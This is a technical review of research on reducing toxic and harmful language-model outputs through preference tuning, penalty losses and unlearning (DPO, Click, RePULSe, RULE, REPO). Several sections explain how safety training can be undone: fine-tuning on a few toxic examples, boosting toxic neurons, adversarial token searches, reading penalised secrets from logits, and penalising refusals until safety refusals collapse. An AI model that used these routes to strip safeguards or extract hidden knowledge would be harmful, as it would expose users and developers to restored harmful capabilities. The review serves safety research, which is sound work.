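In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a preferred non-toxic continuation and a rejected toxic one. They tested the models in 17 languages on about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API and counted those above 0.5 as toxic.

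| Model | At least one toxic text in 25: before | After | Average toxicity score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

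The chance of at least one toxic text fell by 59% to 92%. In every model, this chance fell by at least as large a percentage as the average score did, so the improvement was not limited to typical outputs. The probability also did not simply move to toxic text in languages left out of training. This is fairly good evidence that training on clear pairs can reduce the total probability of toxic text, at least for outputs common enough to appear in 25 samples.

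The result is weaker evidence about rarer toxic continuations, because the continuations were only 20 tokens long and sampling with a top-p threshold of 0.8 excluded many improbable tokens. The experiment also didn't compare against training on the non-toxic texts alone, so the contribution of the penalty is unknown. Li and colleagues also note that earlier work found little transfer between languages when models learned to refuse malicious instructions, so the result may be specific to toxic language.

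In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 365-million-parameter chatbot on safe replies, with and without various penalties, and counted how many provocative prompts led to at least one toxic reply out of 25.

| Training | Prompts with a toxic reply in 25 |
|---|---|
| Safe replies only | 45.0% |
| Safe replies and unlikelihood | 45.3% |
| CRINGE | 43.7% |
| Click | 8.4% |

Adding unlikelihood to training on safe replies brought no improvement, and adding CRINGE brought very little. Both methods had looked much better when Adolphs and colleagues scored one highly probable reply per prompt and found that 94.5% were safe after a single round of CRINGE. The prompts and classifiers differ, but the two results are compatible. If all prompts were equally risky, a 2.3% chance of toxicity per reply would be enough for 43.7% of prompts to produce at least one toxic reply in 25 samples.

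Click starts by sampling 20 replies to each prompt from the model itself. A classifier labels them, and the method pairs up to five toxic replies with safe ones of similar probability. Training then adds this loss to the ordinary loss on safe text:

max(0, 20 + log P(toxic reply) − log P(safe reply)).

Click's loss pushes down the toxic reply's probability at full strength until the safe reply is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable. Unlikelihood's push would have faded long before then. But Click also penalised the model's own replies, whereas unlikelihood training used toxic replies from an existing dataset. Because the experiment changed both the loss and the source of the examples, it does not show which produced the improvement.

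## Training on harmful answers that are sampled on purpose

Click found its negative examples by sampling 20 replies to each prompt, which works when a chatbot is often toxic. But a model that already refuses most harmful requests produces very few harmful answers to train on. Two methods from 2025 deal with this shortage. RePULSe trains a second model to propose bad answers, and RULE repeatedly samples the model and retrains it on the answers that still fail.

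### The sampling problem in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a few answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest. A harmful answer loses probability directly only if the model happens to write it. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model writes four answers each time it gets the prompt, it will write the harmful one about once every 2,500 times. But a training run may use each prompt only two to four times.

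Suppose 20,000 prompts each have a harmful answer with that probability. One pass over them produces 80,000 answers, of which about eight are harmful. For the other prompts, harmful answers can lose probability only indirectly, either because good answers gain it or because the effect of training on those eight examples carries over.

Harmful samples become scarcer as training succeeds. With plain sampling, the average training update against a rare answer is proportional to the answer's probability, so each tenfold reduction in that probability takes about ten times as long as the one before.

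A developer could increase the penalty for very low scores. This pushes the model away from a harmful answer more strongly when one appears, but doesn't make one appear more often. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that such changes usually lower average performance. Another approach trains only on the worst-scoring share of the model's answers. If that share is 1%, the method discards 99 of every 100 answers the model generates, and it still can't train on a harmful answer unless the model happens to write one.

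### How RePULSe works

RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary reward loss and adds a penalty on bad answers. To decide which answers deserve the penalty, it defines a target distribution:

target(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(−β·r(y)).

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly the target favours low-reward answers. The factor p(y) keeps the target on answers the model might give, and the exponential shifts it towards the worst of them. The target changes as the model learns, so the penalty moves to whichever bad answers are still relatively likely.

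Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly, because that would require scoring every possible answer. RePULSe instead trains a second language model, the proposal model q, to imitate it. For each prompt, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposal model writes several answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The proposal model takes a training step towards the target.
3. Each proposed answer gets the weight p(y) · e^(−β·r(y)) / q(y), and the program rescales the weights to add up to one.
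4. The main model writes its own answers, from which the program computes the ordinary reward loss.
5. The main model takes one step that combines the reward loss with gradient ascent on the proposed answers. Each proposed answer counts according to its weight, and a number α sets the strength of the whole penalty.

These are importance weights, like those Angell and colleagues used to estimate harmful mass. They make the penalty on equally bad answers proportional to each answer's probability under the main model, regardless of how often the proposal model generates it.

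The correction can't help with an answer that the proposal model never writes. RePULSe therefore trains the proposal model with a loss that grows when the model misses answers that are likely under the target, which encourages it to cover many kinds of bad answer. In the tests on chat models, a simpler loss with the same aim did worse. Whenever all the proposals for a prompt were identical, the simpler loss made that answer more likely, so the proposal model could get stuck repeating it. RePULSe's loss makes no update in that case.

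The penalty is gradient ascent, because unlikelihood only weakly lowers the probability of improbable tokens. Zhao and colleagues also applied the reward loss to the proposed answers, nearly all of which were bad. This loss favours above-average answers, so it raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the model quickly learned to give low-reward answers. A penalty that compares harmful answers only with each other can therefore move probability from the worst of them to the rest.

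### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, a safe one with reward 5 and a harmful one with reward −5, and that β is 1. If the safe answer has a probability of 0.99 and the harmful one 0.01, their terms in the target are

- safe: 0.99 · e^(−5) = 0.0067
- harmful: 0.01 · e^5 = 1.484

The harmful answer gets 1.484 / (1.484 + 0.0067), or 99.6% of the target, so a proposal model that matches the target would write it almost every time.

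For this two-answer prompt, the reward loss puts an average downward push of 10 · p(1 − p) on the harmful answer's logit, where 10 is the gap between the rewards. The added penalty puts an average downward push of α · (t − p) on the same logit, where t is the harmful answer's share of the target. The table uses an α of 0.1.

| Probability of the harmful answer | Its share of the target | Push from the reward loss | Push from the penalty |
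|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.001 | 0.069 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 0.0000001 | 0.00002 |

The two pushes are equal when the harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100, but at 1 in 10,000 the penalty pushes about 69 times as hard. RePULSe should help most around that point. The penalty also fades as the harmful answer becomes much rarer, because the target includes p(y) as a factor. At 1 in 100 million, the harmful answer gets only about 0.02% of the target, and the safe answer gets almost all of it.

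This would do no damage if the target were exact, because the penalty would still move probability away from the harmful answer on average. But training estimates the target from four or five proposed answers. If all of them are safe, their weights still add to one, so the step penalises good answers at full strength and the reward loss has to offset it. A large α makes this worse. Zhao and colleagues found that values around 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best, and that higher values reduced average performance too much.

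A larger β delays the point at which the weight shifts to safe answers. The harmful answer's share of the weight falls to one half when its probability is about 1 in 22,000 if β is 1, and about 1 in 485 million if β is 2. The best values of β in the experiments were generally between 5 and 30, which would delay the shift much further. But a large β also concentrates the target on the very worst answers. When β is 5, an answer with reward −4 gets 148 times less weight than an equally likely answer with reward −5, although it might do nearly as much harm.

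### A test with two-token answers

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a problem small enough to measure almost exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the single prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward. They counted a continuation as bad if it contained any of about 20 listed tokens, mostly swear words.

With two-token answers, the total probability of the listed words can be computed exactly. One run of the model gives the probability of a bad first token, and about 50,000 more give the probability of a bad second token after each of the other possible first tokens. Few other experiments on negative losses measure a total probability directly instead of estimating it from samples.

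Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and a version of REINFORCE, quickly reduced the probability of bad words at the start of training but reduced it little after that. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods.

The test also gives some indication of where the probability went. Near the end of training, the model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor". These continuations were meaningless but harmless, so they scored well with the classifier, and nothing in the loss rewarded fluent text. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues added a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, and the continuations became sensible and varied, such as "college professor". RePULSe still reached a lower probability of bad words than the comparison method at a similar average return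 (the reward minus that penalty).

The list of bad words did not come from the reward classifier, so a model could not succeed merely by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. But the list covers only some insults, and the calculation doesn't measure whether any probability moved to insults that aren't on it.

### Tests on small chat models

The larger tests used two chat models and a mix of ordinary and harmful prompts. In each case, a separate reward model provided the scores.

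| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as a bad output | below −5 | below −7 |
| Training prompts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Test prompts and answers to each | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Training runs with different random seeds | 10 | 5 |

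For each method and setting, Zhao and colleagues plotted the average return against the rate of bad outputs. A penalty for moving away from the original model makes some trade-off between the two unavoidable. The model with the highest return gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/c), where r is the answer's reward and c is the strength of the penalty. In the larger test, c was 2. If a harmful answer started at 1% and had a reward 10 points below the safe one, that model would give it a probability of about 1 in 15,000, and lowering that probability further would reduce the return.

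RePULSe gave a better trade-off than PPO, REINFORCE and a version of REINFORCE with an extra penalty for low rewards. In the smaller test, the advantage appeared only at low rates of bad outputs. RePULSe also did better than a version that took its bad examples from the main model instead of the proposal model. Both versions used the same target and penalty, so the result supports the idea that plain sampling had limited the penalty's effect.

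Zhao and colleagues also compared the average return of the worst 0.01% of answers in the smaller test and the worst 0.3% in the larger one, and reached similar conclusions. They chose these percentages to match the rewards of outputs they had counted as bad, so bad outputs were probably about that rare. At those rates, a single evaluation would include only about five bad answers in the smaller test and 30 in the larger one, which is why the repeated runs matter.

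RePULSe generates answers from two models, so it would use about twice as much computing time as the other methods if all were trained for the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same total number of samples, which meant training the main model for two passes over the prompts with RePULSe and four with the other methods. RePULSe's lead grew when every method made the same number of passes.

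The result depends on the main model having little left to gain from further training. Zhao and colleagues chose strong penalties for moving away from the original model partly so that training would converge quickly. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat methods that had trained for two passes, but it did much worse than the same methods after four. They expect it would eventually outperform them with much more computing power, but they didn't test this.

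### What the tests counted as bad

The same reward model was used to guide training and to classify outputs as bad, so the rates are less independent than those in the two-token test. As in the CRINGE experiment, part of the improvement could come from outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading answers, and set them low enough that most answers below them were clearly bad. They acknowledge that this misses some undesirable answers. Harmful answers that score just above a threshold could therefore become more likely without changing the measured rate.

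Another problem with the smaller test is that its 20-token answers are too short to show whether the model goes on to help with a harmful request. After training, the 135-million-parameter model typically responded to such a request by praising the question and adding a disclaimer, such as "I don't have personal experiences or opinions, but", and the answer was cut off there. The published answers from the larger model are clearer, because it openly refuses to assist with theft or violence and still explains how to use a plunger.

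On ordinary prompts, such as a question about drinking water, the proposal model tended to write nonsense, because the worst answer to such a prompt is a confused one. Part of the penalty therefore reduced poor answers in general, so a fall in the rate of low-reward outputs is only partly a fall in harmful ones.

Testing with an attacker comes closer to measuring rare answers. For each of ten held-out requests, Zhao and colleagues used an automatic search to find ten extra tokens that made a harmful reply more likely. They sampled 1,000 answers and counted the attack as a success if any was bad. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate compared with the other methods, but ten requests are too few to show by how much.

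### How well a second model can find failures

A proposal model can miss whole kinds of bad answer. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a model pushed to produce a rare failure can concentrate on a few failures that are easy to find. To estimate how likely a failure is, their method alters a copy of the model until it produces the failure more often. The method checks how uneven the importance weights are and moves the copy back towards the original when a few samples start to dominate. RePULSe has no such check, although the loss for its proposal model has a similar purpose.

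In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such samplers match a model's real failures. They used an 800-million-parameter Qwen model to generate 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts, then searched the answers for simple features such as profanity or a mention of goblins. This gave them real examples of behaviours whose probabilities ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then gave each method a limited budget to build a sampler for each of 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour.

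No method was both efficient and accurate. Requesting the behaviour in a system prompt took little compute, but the answers differed from those the model gives on its own. Fine-tuning on real examples came much closer, but it needed about a million runs of the model per task just to catch up with the prompting methods. The other training methods, including the one from which RePULSe takes its loss for the proposal model, were no more efficient. They failed mostly on the rarest behaviours, where they found few examples to learn from.

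These results suggest that RePULSe's proposal model misses some bad answers, especially since it writes only about ten answers per prompt in the smaller test and has to apply what it learns on one prompt to others. However, Xun and colleagues gave each method only a yes-or-no signal for whether an answer showed the behaviour. RePULSe uses graded rewards, so an answer slightly worse than average can guide the proposal model before any truly harmful one appears. Zhao and colleagues found that a yes-or-no threshold generally worked worse for this reason. Graded scores help only if a higher score means an answer is closer to harm, and many failures have no obvious halfway point.

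Zhao and colleagues also expect the problem to grow as models improve. If the original model hardly ever gives bad answers, the proposal model has little to learn from. A capable proposal model is also a security risk, because it has been trained to be harmful and someone could steal or leak it.

Another approach needs no second model because it samples only from the original. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers seem more likely to end in failure, and regularly shift their sampling toward those. They designed the method to measure rare failures, but the failures it finds could in principle also serve as negative examples.

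### How RULE works

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed RULE for unlearning, after finding that penalised models still leaked facts when sampled many times. Ordinary unlearning suppresses a fixed list of answers, so other wordings of the same fact can survive. RULE updates the list by sampling the model. On TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors, it works as follows:

1. Train the model to forget the chosen authors in the ordinary way.
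2. Sample 20 answers to each question about them, and five to each question about the authors it should remember.
3. Use a language-understanding model to pick out the correct answers.
4. Add the correct answers about forgotten authors to the set to be suppressed, and those about remembered authors to the set to be kept.
5. Train for five passes over the enlarged sets.

Steps 2 to 5 run three times. This resembles the repeated version of CRINGE, which also labels the model's new answers and trains on them. The whole process takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

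The main version uses gradient ascent on the unwanted answers and ordinary training on the others. The earlier tests included the same two losses with a fixed set of answers, so comparing the results with those tests shows how much the new examples help. The table gives the chance of at least one leak in k answers and the share of correct answers about the authors the model should remember.

| Training on TOFU | k = 1 | k = 128 | Remembered authors |
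|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| RULE, same losses | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |
| Retraining on preferred answers only | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |

When the penalty was applied to a fixed set of examples, the model was still almost certain to leak at least once in 128 answers on most questions. Taking the examples from the model's own samples reduced that chance to 4.1%. Some of the difference may come from the extra training, since RULE adds up to 15 passes. The model also became better on the authors it was meant to remember, probably because the retain set included additional correct answers.

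The method in the third row also samples the model repeatedly but has no penalty. It fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers that a preference model scores highest. This greatly reduced leaks, so fresh samples are useful even without a penalty, but RULE leaked less and kept much more of the other knowledge.

### Forgetting or avoidance

RULE's leak@128 of 0.041 is about one-fifteenth of the 0.622 scored by a model that never saw the facts and could only guess. This is too low to be explained by ignorance alone.

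One explanation is that the model has learned to avoid the right answers. Suppose that a question about an author's genre has five plausible answers, and a model with no information about the author picks among them at random. The chance that it would never pick the right one in 128 attempts is less than one in a trillion. A model that repeatedly gives the four wrong answers but never the right one must therefore contain some information about which answer is correct. Anyone who sampled it enough could work out the answer by elimination, which would be a privacy failure.

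Another explanation is that the model responds to questions about these authors with evasive or meaningless text. It would then leave out every answer, not just the correct one. The leak score can't distinguish these cases, because it records only whether the correct answer appears. Counting the wrong answers would help. If the model still names the other plausible genres at the usual rates, it is avoiding the correct answer specifically.

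The goal for harmful requests is avoidance, so both explanations would count as success, but an evasive model is more likely to become less useful on similar harmless questions.

### RULE on unseen questions

The TOFU result may exaggerate what RULE would achieve in practice. The training samples came from the test questions, and the same language-understanding model selected the leaks for training and graded the final answers.

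In an experiment on BBC news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write training questions from the articles and checked that none of them appeared among the test questions. They started from the model already trained with BLUR-NPO, sampled 50 answers per question in each round, and used NPO as the penalty.

| Highest word-overlap score, BBC news | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Articles to remember |
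|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE, starting from BLUR-NPO | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

RULE made the model slightly worse for a single answer but better for repeated attempts. This is the pattern one would hope for, since training on sampled failures mainly improves results over many attempts. But the improvement is small compared with the one on TOFU, and the model lost some of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. The two tests also use different models, penalties and scores, so the difference may not be due only to the new questions. Word overlap gives partial credit for a few matching words, which makes a score near zero harder to reach. Even so, the news test is the better guide to a deployed chatbot, because users will ask questions that training didn't include.

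### What each method could miss

RULE samples from the model itself, so it still has a milder form of the sampling problem. If a question has a 5% chance of producing a leak, 20 answers have a 64% chance of including at least one. That falls to 18% if the leak's probability is 1%, and to 2% if it is 0.1%. Twenty answers were enough on TOFU, where more than a quarter of the answers leaked after training with the same penalty on a fixed set. But if a chat model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 20 answers to each of 400 prompts would include fewer than one harmful answer on average, so RULE would have almost nothing to add to its training set.

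RePULSe could do better on such a model because it trains a proposal model to produce bad answers, rather than relying on the main model to sample them by chance. RULE samples answers in proportion to their real probabilities, so the wordings it misses tend to be rare. RePULSe's proposal model, however, may miss a fairly common kind of harmful answer because it never learned to write it, and the importance weights can't reveal the omission. A developer could guard against this by also penalising bad answers among the main model's own samples, as RePULSe's reward loss already does to some extent.

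The methods also depend on different judges. RULE checks each answer against a known correct one. This works for facts but not for harmful requests, because no single reference answer covers every useful set of instructions, so a harm classifier would have to replace the check. RePULSe can use any reward model, but it trains two models using its scores, so an error in the scores can distort both the search for bad answers and the training against them. Testing the finished model with a different judge would reveal some of these errors.

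RePULSe and RULE search for bad answers to prompts that the developer supplies. They don't search for new prompts, whereas He and Glass searched for inputs that made a chosen insult likely. The choice of prompts can matter more than the number of samples, because rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining RePULSe with methods that find hostile prompts, so that the proposal model can search for more bad answers to each one.

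## Evidence from inside the model and from side effects

A model may stop writing insults because it has lost the ability, or because training has made insults improbable while the parts of the network that produce them still work. Samples look the same in both cases, but the difference matters when the prompt or the weights change. An unusual prompt can put the network in a state that training never covered, and a little fine-tuning can reverse a small adjustment much faster than it can teach a missing ability. Researchers have therefore examined the inside of these networks and tried to bring the behaviour back.

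### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

An influential early study is by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-2 medium, an old model with 24 layers. A hidden state x passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from 4,096 neurons, each with a key vector k and a value vector v. A neuron adds

φ(x · k) · v,

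where φ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines which tokens it makes more likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's last hidden state. It was right 94% of the time. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe's weights. The tokens these vectors promote most are largely swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of the vectors from the last hidden state cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors influence what the model writes.

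Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed, and every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the hidden state, away from those neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it.

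To check this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven keys multiplied by ten | 0.458 | 23.3 |

Boosting the toxic neurons tenfold after DPO brought the toxicity back in full, so the toxic vectors still worked. This is weaker evidence about how DPO reduced toxicity, because the same boost might make any version of the model abusive. Applying it to the original model would show how much of the effect comes from the boost alone.

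### Later studies of DPO and toxicity

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took the original model and set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. Doing this to the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's improvement in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B. Quieting toxic neurons therefore explains only a minor part of the improvement, even in the model that Lee and colleagues studied.

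Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed the hidden state less towards toxicity than before and the rest pushed it more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without training by changing the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. The toxicity score ended at least as low as after DPO in all four models, though text quality fell somewhat on one measure. They conclude that DPO leaves harmful abilities "thinly masked" and that small disturbances anywhere in the network could expose them. This would make the behaviour easier to restore than Lee and colleagues' account implies, since an attacker wouldn't need to find particular neurons.

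One small experiment suggests that DPO sometimes changes more than this. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used DPO to train Gemma-3-1B on pairs of its own replies, which a toxicity classifier had ranked. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. New probes, trained on the model's activity after DPO, scored a toxic reply above a harmless one only 77% of the time, compared with 93% when a probe had ranked the training pairs instead of the classifier. Ordinary DPO had apparently made toxicity harder to read from the hidden states. But Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, and a model can keep an ability in a form that a linear probe misses.

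Fine-tuning is a more direct test of whether the behaviour can return. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and NPO with their own method, REPO. REPO trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations using the model's hidden state at each token, and trains the model so that the classifier can't tell them apart. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. Sepahvand and colleagues then fine-tuned the model produced by each method on ten of the toxic examples.

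| Toxicity score | Original | After training | After ten toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 medium**, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| NPO | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.377 |
| REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| **Gemma-2B**, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

In GPT-2, fine-tuning on ten toxic examples brought back about half of the toxicity that DPO or NPO had removed, and 29% of what REPO had removed. In Gemma, it brought back a quarter of what DPO had removed. Fine-tuning that Gemma model on 1,000 harmless examples had exactly the same effect, so someone could undo part of the training by accident.

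Results for toxicity may not carry over to dangerous instructions. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) found that an unlearning method designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. One that targeted a separate toxicity direction in each of nine layers reduced it by 6% to 24%. The two kinds of harm seem to depend on different parts of a model. The most careful test of whether training removes knowledge uses facts rather than toxic text.

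### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If a model recovers a fact after fine-tuning on that fact, it may simply have learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by using facts that give no clues to one another. Knowing when Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Their test has three steps:

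1. Make the model unlearn all the facts in a set.
2. Retrain it on four fifths of them (628 questions).
3. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

Retraining can't teach the model the facts in the last fifth, so if it answers those questions correctly again, the information must have stayed in the weights.

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent on the facts combined with ordinary training on other text, RMU, which scrambles internal representations, and training on wrong answers. They measured success by the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the last fifth of the facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

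The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the sets that tested knowledge from pretraining, which covered historical dates, general knowledge, and hazardous questions about biology and cybersecurity. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions have four options and a model that guesses gets a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, or about 80% of the original's lead over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of unlearning with RMU until the model had lost most of its other abilities, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the dates.

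The result was different for knowledge from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing, after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it remained high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, so later training can erase them more easily. Only one of their datasets tests this. If the result holds generally, penalties look more thorough in experiments on TOFU than they would be against knowledge from pretraining, because the model also learns about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning.

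Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects hidden knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held every birth year. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test could still miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

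Most later work also finds that knowledge survives unlearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models quickly regained facts about TOFU authors when fine-tuned on them after gradient ascent or NPO. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless text can also bring forgotten facts back, especially text with the same sentence structure. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some forgotten information without changing the weights, by adding a vector to the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains theoretically how a model's output stage can hide information that its hidden states still contain.

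The depth of unlearning varies. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared a model's hidden states for questions that name a subject with those for anonymous versions of the same questions. The differences point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Across five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, it was harder to get models with more scattered differences to recall the subject by putting examples in the prompt. The correlation was about −0.5, and the pattern differed for other attacks.

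### Learning from text that training only penalises

A penalty can also put information into a model, because the network has to store something about an exact text to make it improbable without affecting similar texts. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) asked whether a model could later use what it had stored. He was concerned that developers might penalise examples containing a leaked password or a security flaw, and so teach the model the secret.

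He used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and passwords of 16 tokens drawn at random from a set of 26. Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". It could do no better than chance, which is 1 in 26 per token.
2. DPO penalised 2,560 particular passwords after "regular", with random passwords as the preferred answers. Half of the network's layers stayed fixed.
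3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the training from the earlier phases continued.

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, appeared only as rejected answers, so the model was never rewarded for writing them. Yet after "reverse", it gave their tokens a probability 13% above chance on average. The effect was consistent across eight runs and is very unlikely to be luck.

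Roger sketches a circuit that could produce this effect, but didn't look for it in the trained model. In this circuit, the network stores each penalised password once, and the first word determines whether that password becomes less likely ("regular") or more likely ("reverse"). A network that learned this rule from the 95% would apply it to the other 5% too. Since the effect is so small, the model must have learned phase 3 mostly password by password.

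A 13% gain per token raises the average probability from 3.8% to 4.3%. Over 16 tokens it makes a whole password about seven times more likely, but the chance of writing it is still only about 1 in 6 billion trillion, too low for anyone to extract a password by sampling from this model. The 13% figure comes from the best moment of phase 3, although random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance. The effect disappeared without the two prefixes, without the fixed layers, when a quarter or more of the passwords were held out, and in some other Pythia models.

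Someone who can read the model's logits could find a penalised password more easily. Roger points out that they could look for tokens with abnormally low scores, which would reveal the password without the model ever writing it.

The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but it depended on a phase that rewarded most of the text previously penalised, and ordinary safety training has no such phase. Roger also distinguishes the effect from jailbreaks, which mostly elicit information the model learned in pretraining. The risk is greatest when a negative example contains something new to the model, such as an expert's instructions for a weapon. On-policy examples seldom contain anything new to the model, which is another reason to prefer them.

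### Penalising refusals in one area

Side effects can be much larger when the penalty falls on safe text. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, wanted to adapt models to uses where some refusals are unhelpful, such as medical chatbots. They collected a model's own refusals in one area and penalised them with NPO. The training data contained no harmful answers.

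Penalising refusals about cybersecurity reduced them and had limited side effects. In a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, these refusals fell from 67% to 6%. Refusals in a general "safety" category fell from 94% to 64%, and other areas changed little. In a Qwen model of the same size, refusals about cybersecurity fell from 93% to 10%, and the largest side effect was a drop of about 10 percentage points.

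Penalising refusals in the safety category had much wider effects. The last column for each model shows results for a second version of the method, which added ordinary likelihood training on refusals from the other areas and on harmless conversations.

| Refusals | Mistral: before | Penalty | With added examples | Qwen: before | Penalty | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
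| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 100% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The added examples fully restored Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity, but recovery elsewhere was partial. The examples also came from the same areas as the test, so the results don't show that a developer could protect an area nobody thought to include.

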